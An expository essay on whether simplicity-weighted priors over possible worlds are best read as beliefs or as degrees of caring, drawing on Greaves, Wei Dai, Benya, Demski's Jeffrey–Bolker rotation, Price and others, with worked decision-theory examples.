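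An agent's bets can separate its beliefs from its values only if the prize is worth the same to it in every world. Leonard Savage's decision theory, which Hilary Greaves summarises in *Understanding Deutsch's probability in a deterministic multiverse* (2004), assumes this. In this theory, an agent that would rather receive a prize in A than the same prize in B considers A more likely, and enough such comparisons determine a unique set of probabilities. The caring agent, however, values a life saved in A differently from a life saved in B.

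Matolcsi (2026), in *Probabilities are not the right concept*, looks for a prize that would let bets measure a person's probabilities. Money doesn't work for a bet on hyperinflation, because the winnings would be nearly worthless. Chocolate fails in the Sleeping Beauty problem. Researchers wake a sleeper once if a fair coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and erase her memory of each waking. Each time she wakes, she chooses between a chocolate if the coin landed heads and a fresh lottery that pays a chocolate with probability p. If two forgotten chocolates are twice as good as one, she is indifferent when p is 1/3. If two are no better than one, she is indifferent when p is about 0.382. Her "probability" of heads therefore depends on how she values repeated experiences.

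Matolcsi's best candidate is a happy planet that appears far away, where nothing on Earth affects it. Even this fails for a question like "Are we in a simulation?", because the planet could appear inside or outside the simulation. It also can't distinguish a belief in simplicity from a preference for it, because an agent that cares less about complicated worlds values a happy planet less if it appears in one.

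### Wei Dai's four readings

In *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, Wei Dai sets out four interpretations of such weights, each with difficulties.

| Which possible worlds are real | What a world's weight measures | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| One | How likely it is to be the real one | It seems arbitrary which world is real, and most possible worlds contain no life. We know nothing about the process that selected it, so we have no basis for a prior. |
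| All | How likely the agent is to be in it | Before any observation, nothing favours one world over another, but the weights can't all be equal. |
| All, to different degrees | How real it is | It seems arbitrary which worlds are more real, and we know nothing about what determines this. |
| All | How much the agent cares about it | It seems arbitrary which worlds matter more, and the question adds to the already hard problem of what to value. |

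Dai considers arbitrariness the main problem. A prior should represent complete ignorance, but a universal prior contains information, because anyone who inspects it can work out which universal machine it uses. Saying that evolution has given people useful priors doesn't solve this if evolution works like a learner that updates on evidence, because it then needs a prior too. Dai leans towards the fourth reading because people are allowed to have arbitrary values.

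A commenter asked why, in that case, anyone should care about simple worlds rather than worlds where everything turns out as they wish. Dai asked in reply whether the commenter would start spending everything on lottery tickets if someone proved that all possible worlds are real. If not, Dai argued, the commenter already cares more about simple worlds. Dai added that values are open to argument, so choosing a prior becomes a task for moral philosophy.

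### How much should simplicity matter?

Benya (2014), in *I like simplicity, but not THAT much*, agrees that simple worlds matter more but doubts that each extra bit should halve a world's importance. The post starts from a version of the physicist Max Tegmark's multiverse in which all mathematically possible worlds exist equally, so some version of the reader is about to see purple pumpkins fall from the sky.

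Scott Garrabrant and Paul Christiano suggested that people can ignore the pumpkins because they care more about simple worlds. Benya combines this with Dai's updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses in advance what it will do in every situation it might face. The best plan ignores the possibility of pumpkins because that works well in the worlds the agent cares about most.

Benya finds one consequence unsettling. In a world with our laws of physics, but where someone once intervened to stop orchids from evolving, scientists would discover the same simple laws and wrongly conclude that they themselves were a product of those laws alone. Our own world could be the altered one, with orchids the result of the intervention. Benya thinks it very unlikely in advance that anyone's world has a really simple description, but still argues that everyone should act as if theirs does, because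 this gives the best results in the worlds that are simple.

The objection to the exchange rate comes from another thought experiment. A bell rings, and a "sonorous voice" tells everyone on Earth that they live in a multiverse where no world exists more than another. If the claim is true, some version of every reader will hear this voice. Benya considers the claim likely but not certain, and proposes acting as if some worlds exist more than others until one obviously disorderly event happens, and only then acting as if all exist equally.

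Under weights of 2^(−K), this plan makes little sense if the claim is true. If the voice takes 300 bits to describe, the world with the voice matters about 10⁹⁰ times less than the same world without it, so the plan would act on the truth only where it hardly matters. But the plan seems rather good to Benya, which suggests that one disorderly event shouldn't reduce a world's importance nearly so much.

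Suppose equal existence has a probability of 0.9, and that acting on the true hypothesis everywhere is worth 100 points and acting on the false one is worth nothing. An agent that always assumes equal existence scores 90. Benya's plan scores 10 from the case where some worlds exist more, plus 0.9 times its score in disorderly worlds if all worlds exist equally. With weights of 2^(−K), its score in disorderly worlds is small. If disorderly worlds made up 95 of the 100 points, the plan would score 10 + 0.9 × 95 = 95.5.

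Benya also thinks that more is at stake if existence comes in degrees, because the difference between living and dying tomorrow would then matter far more than the difference between a simple world and one with a single strange event. If the stakes in that case were 1,000 instead of 100, the plan would score at least 100 and win even with weights of 2^(−K). This argument needs a common unit for comparing the stakes under two different accounts of what exists, and it is unclear what that unit would be.

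Benya concludes that one should keep believing in equal existence as the least confused view, but spend effort on the alternatives because so much would depend on them. One possibility is that the idea of "all possible Turing machines" (all possible programs) is incoherent. Some experiences we can imagine, such as the falling pumpkins, might then be mathematically impossible.

### Replies to Benya

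Dai replied that the universal prior is only meant to be "not too different" from whatever prior is right, with observations making up the difference. Similarly, a human brain holds a finite amount of information, so its distribution of concern can't be too far from a universal one. But this argument is weaker for concern than for belief, because observations can't correct the weights. If our true values take 1,000 bits to describe, the universal weights could undervalue some worlds by a factor of about 2¹⁰⁰⁰.

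Garrabrant first attributed Benya's intuition to risk aversion, then decided that perhaps simplicity does matter that much. Each world can be treated as a program at the start of an infinite tape of random bits. An n-bit program begins a fraction 2^(−n) of all tapes, so caring about every tape equally means weighting programs by simplicity. This may still seem unfair, because many short programs never read the rest of the tape, so all the tapes that begin with such a program produce identical worlds, and a million copies of one good thing seem worth less than a million different good things. Garrabrant suspected that this intuition about diminishing returns applies only within a world. Benya replied that this missed the point, which was that a world with one disorderly event still seems fairly simple.

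Daniel Kokotajlo objected that one can rescue any theory by adjusting one's values. Suppose the universe is so large that every physically possible thing happens somewhere. Someone could then justify acting as if a teapot orbits between Mars and Jupiter by caring most about their copies in solar systems with such a teapot.

Kokotajlo also asked whether Garrabrant would go back to valuing all worlds equally if someone proved that simple worlds exist more. If the concern for simplicity were a separate preference, it would remain and multiply with the new weights, so ten extra bits would reduce a world's weight by a factor of about a million instead of 1,024. Garrabrant replied that the objective weights would replace the subjective ones, so simplicity would not count twice. This answer is consistent, but it makes the concern for simple worlds look more like a substitute for a missing belief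 than an ordinary preference.

### Jeffrey–Bolker rotation

Some theories of preference allow an agent's probabilities and utilities to change together without changing any of its preferences. In the decision theory of Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker, an agent ranks events by how much it would welcome the news that they are true. Each event E has a probability P(E) and a value V(E), the expected utility if E is true. Vladimir Nesov, in *Bayesian Utility* (2009), multiplies the two to get

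Q(E) = P(E) · V(E)

If two events can't both happen, the P of one or the other happening is the sum of their Ps, and the same is true of Q. The value of any event is its Q divided by its P.

Abram Demski's *Probability is Real, and Value is Complex* draws each event as an arrow with horizontal coordinate P and vertical coordinate Q, a geometry it credits to Garrabrant. Better events have steeper arrows. Rotating all the arrows by the same angle preserves their order, as long as no P becomes negative. But it changes their coordinates, so the same preferences correspond to different probabilities and values.

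In Demski's example, an agent chooses between a left and a right path without knowing which of two equally likely worlds it is in. In Left World, the left path leads to a golden city and the right one to bandits. In Right World, the left path leads to a swamp and the right one to a pleasant village. Turning the arrows by 30 degrees and rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1 gives these figures:

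| Path and world | Probability | Value | Probability after turning | Value after turning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left path, Left World | 25% | 1 | 11% | 3.73 |
| Left path, Right World | 25% | −0.5 | 32% | 0.06 |
| Right path, Left World | 25% | −1 | 39% | −0.27 |
| Right path, Right World | 25% | 0.5 | 18% | 1.51 |

The left path scores higher both times, by 0.25 to −0.25 before turning and by 0.97 to 0.29 after it. But the agent's beliefs are now strange, because taking the left path lowers its probability of Left World from 50 to 25 per cent, as if the choice of path were evidence about the world.

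Demski concludes that probability and utility are meaningless in isolation, and that this makes it somewhat more natural to think of probabilities as a measure of caring. One commenter asked why this was more than a mathematical trick. Another preferred the physicist E. T. Jaynes's approach, which derives probabilities from the consistency of beliefs before introducing utilities. A third compared the rotation to finance, where traders price assets by raising the probabilities of bad outcomes instead of treating money as more valuable when times are bad.

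The rotation gives only limited support to the view that the split is conventional. The new probability of an event is

P′(E) = aP(E) + bQ(E) = P(E) · [a + bV(E)]

for some constants a and b. The factor in brackets depends only on the event's value, so two equally good worlds always keep the same relative probability, however much their complexities differ. A rotation therefore can't in general turn a belief in simple worlds into a concern for them. It is also impossible if some events are arbitrarily good and others arbitrarily bad, because some probabilities would become negative.

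The believing and caring agents in the first table would rank some events differently. Suppose 10 people live in each world whatever the agent does. The believing agent would be equally pleased to learn that it is in A or in B. For the caring agent, A is worth 16 and B is worth 4. But neither agent can choose which world it is in, so this difference never affects their actions. Demski considers it a drawback that the theory requires agents to have preferences even between events they can't control.

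Nesov also shows that an agent's ranking of events limits which probabilities it can have. If outcomes a, b and c are equally likely and a is better than b, then "a or c" must be better than "b or c", whatever the utilities. If a is much less likely than b, the order can reverse. For example, if a, b and c have probabilities 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3 and utilities 3, 2 and 0, the expected utility is 0.75 given "a or c" and 1.33 given "b or c".

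### Learning from evidence

An agent that treats the weights as a measure of how much it cares about each world can still respond to evidence. Suppose it plans one action for seeing a red light and another for seeing a blue one. The action it plans for red affects only the worlds where the light is red, so it chooses that action by its results in those worlds, weighted in proportion to their original weights. An agent that treats the weights as beliefs does the same after updating on the red light.

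The belief and preference readings lead to different choices when an action also affects worlds that the evidence has ruled out. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and asks the agent for $100 if it lands tails. If it lands heads, they give the agent $10,000, but only if they predict that the agent would have paid after tails. Once the coin has landed tails, an agent that believes only this world is real gains nothing by paying, unless it committed itself earlier. An agent that cares equally about both worlds has a reason to pay, because being willing to pay loses $100 in this world but gains $10,000 in the other.

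Greaves introduced the term "caring measure" in work on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible result of a measurement occurs on some branch of reality. In *Understanding Deutsch's probability in a deterministic multiverse*, an agent cares about its future selves in proportion to the weights that quantum mechanics gives their branches. Greaves argues that these weights can also serve as evidence for the theory. Suppose the agent is equally confident in two theories, which give the branch with result "up" weights of 0.9 and 0.5. If it sees "up", Bayes' rule raises its confidence in the first theory to 0.9/1.4, or 64 per cent. An agent that updated in some other way would accept some series of bets that loses it money on every branch.

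Greaves admits that this argument doesn't apply to an agent that considers the result irrelevant and stays at 50 per cent. The philosopher Huw Price asks in *Probability in the Everett World* (2006) what could make one caring measure better than another. This question is harder to answer for simplicity than for quantum mechanics, which at least supplies a physical quantity to use as the weight.

Price also argues, in *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* (2008), that if all branches are real, a rational agent need not maximise a weighted sum over them. In the first example, suppose a third option would save 5 people in A and 15 in B. It scores 4 + 3 = 7, so an agent that maximises the sum rejects it in favour of saving 10 people in A. But an agent that believes both worlds are real might choose it so that both get some help. The product argument depends on both agents adding up weighted utilities,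 which is easier to justify if only one world is real.

### Calibration, disagreement and the choice of machine

If weights are beliefs, an agent can discover that they are badly calibrated. Suppose recessions and booms are equally common, but a dollar is worth one and a half times as much in a recession. A trader could price assets correctly by assuming that recessions have a probability of 60 per cent and that a dollar is always worth the same. But a long record would show that recessions occur only 50 per cent of the time. Weights that measure how much an agent cares about each world don't predict frequencies. If a fair-looking coin lands heads a thousand times in a row, an agent with such weights can conclude only that it is in a world that matters less to it.

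Kokotajlo imagined two groups that use different simplicity priors and therefore make different predictions about an experiment in a giant particle collider. If the priors are beliefs, the result favours one group. But if they are values, the groups have an ethical disagreement that no result could settle, and the group whose prediction failed would just note that its world is more complicated than the ones it cares about most. This is a serious objection to treating the priors as values, because simplicity priors were attractive for their predictions.

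Matolcsi raises a similar worry about treating probabilities as purely subjective. Assigning a 50 per cent chance to Bigfoot standing in the next room seems to be a mistake, not a matter of taste like preferring vanilla ice cream. But there is a universal machine on which "the laws of physics plus Bigfoot next door" is a very short program. Different machines would lead to the same predictions given unlimited evidence, but a person deciding whether to open the door has only a limited amount.

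Choosing a machine means something different on each reading of the weights. If the weights are beliefs, it means assuming something about the world before seeing any evidence. If they are degrees of reality, there is a correct machine, but we have no way to identify it. If they are degrees of concern, the choice is one of values. On that reading, an AIXI with one of Leike and Hutter's dogmatic priors refuses to explore because it cares most about a world in which exploring would end all reward, and it is not mistaken to refuse.

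Matolcsi keeps probabilities for everyday questions such as whether it will rain, but gives them up for questions about simulations or the supernatural. For those, Matolcsi would ask which action has better consequences across all the possible worlds. One commenter objected that the argument counts against particular definitions of probability, not against probabilistic reasoning in general. Matolcsi's approach also still requires choosing how much weight to give each world.

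### Why a penalty on the policy is different

A penalty λK(π) on the agent's own policy can't become part of the prior over environments. The weight 2^(−K(ν)) can be treated as part of either the probability or the utility because it depends only on the environment ν, whereas the penalty depends only on the policy π. If two policies earn the same reward in every environment but one takes 100 bits more to describe, their expected rewards are equal under every prior, but the penalty lowers the longer policy's score by 100λ more.

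Changing the utilities as well as the prior doesn't help if utility depends only on what happens. In the earlier two-branch example, no such utility function reproduces the penalised agent's ranking of the policies, whatever probabilities the branches have.

The penalty can move into the utility function only if utility may depend on the policy itself. The weights w(ν) add up to 1, so

Σ_ν w(ν) · V_ν(π) − λK(π) = Σ_ν w(ν) · [V_ν(π) − λK(π)]

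The penalty then lowers the value of π by the same amount in every environment and leaves the weights as they were.
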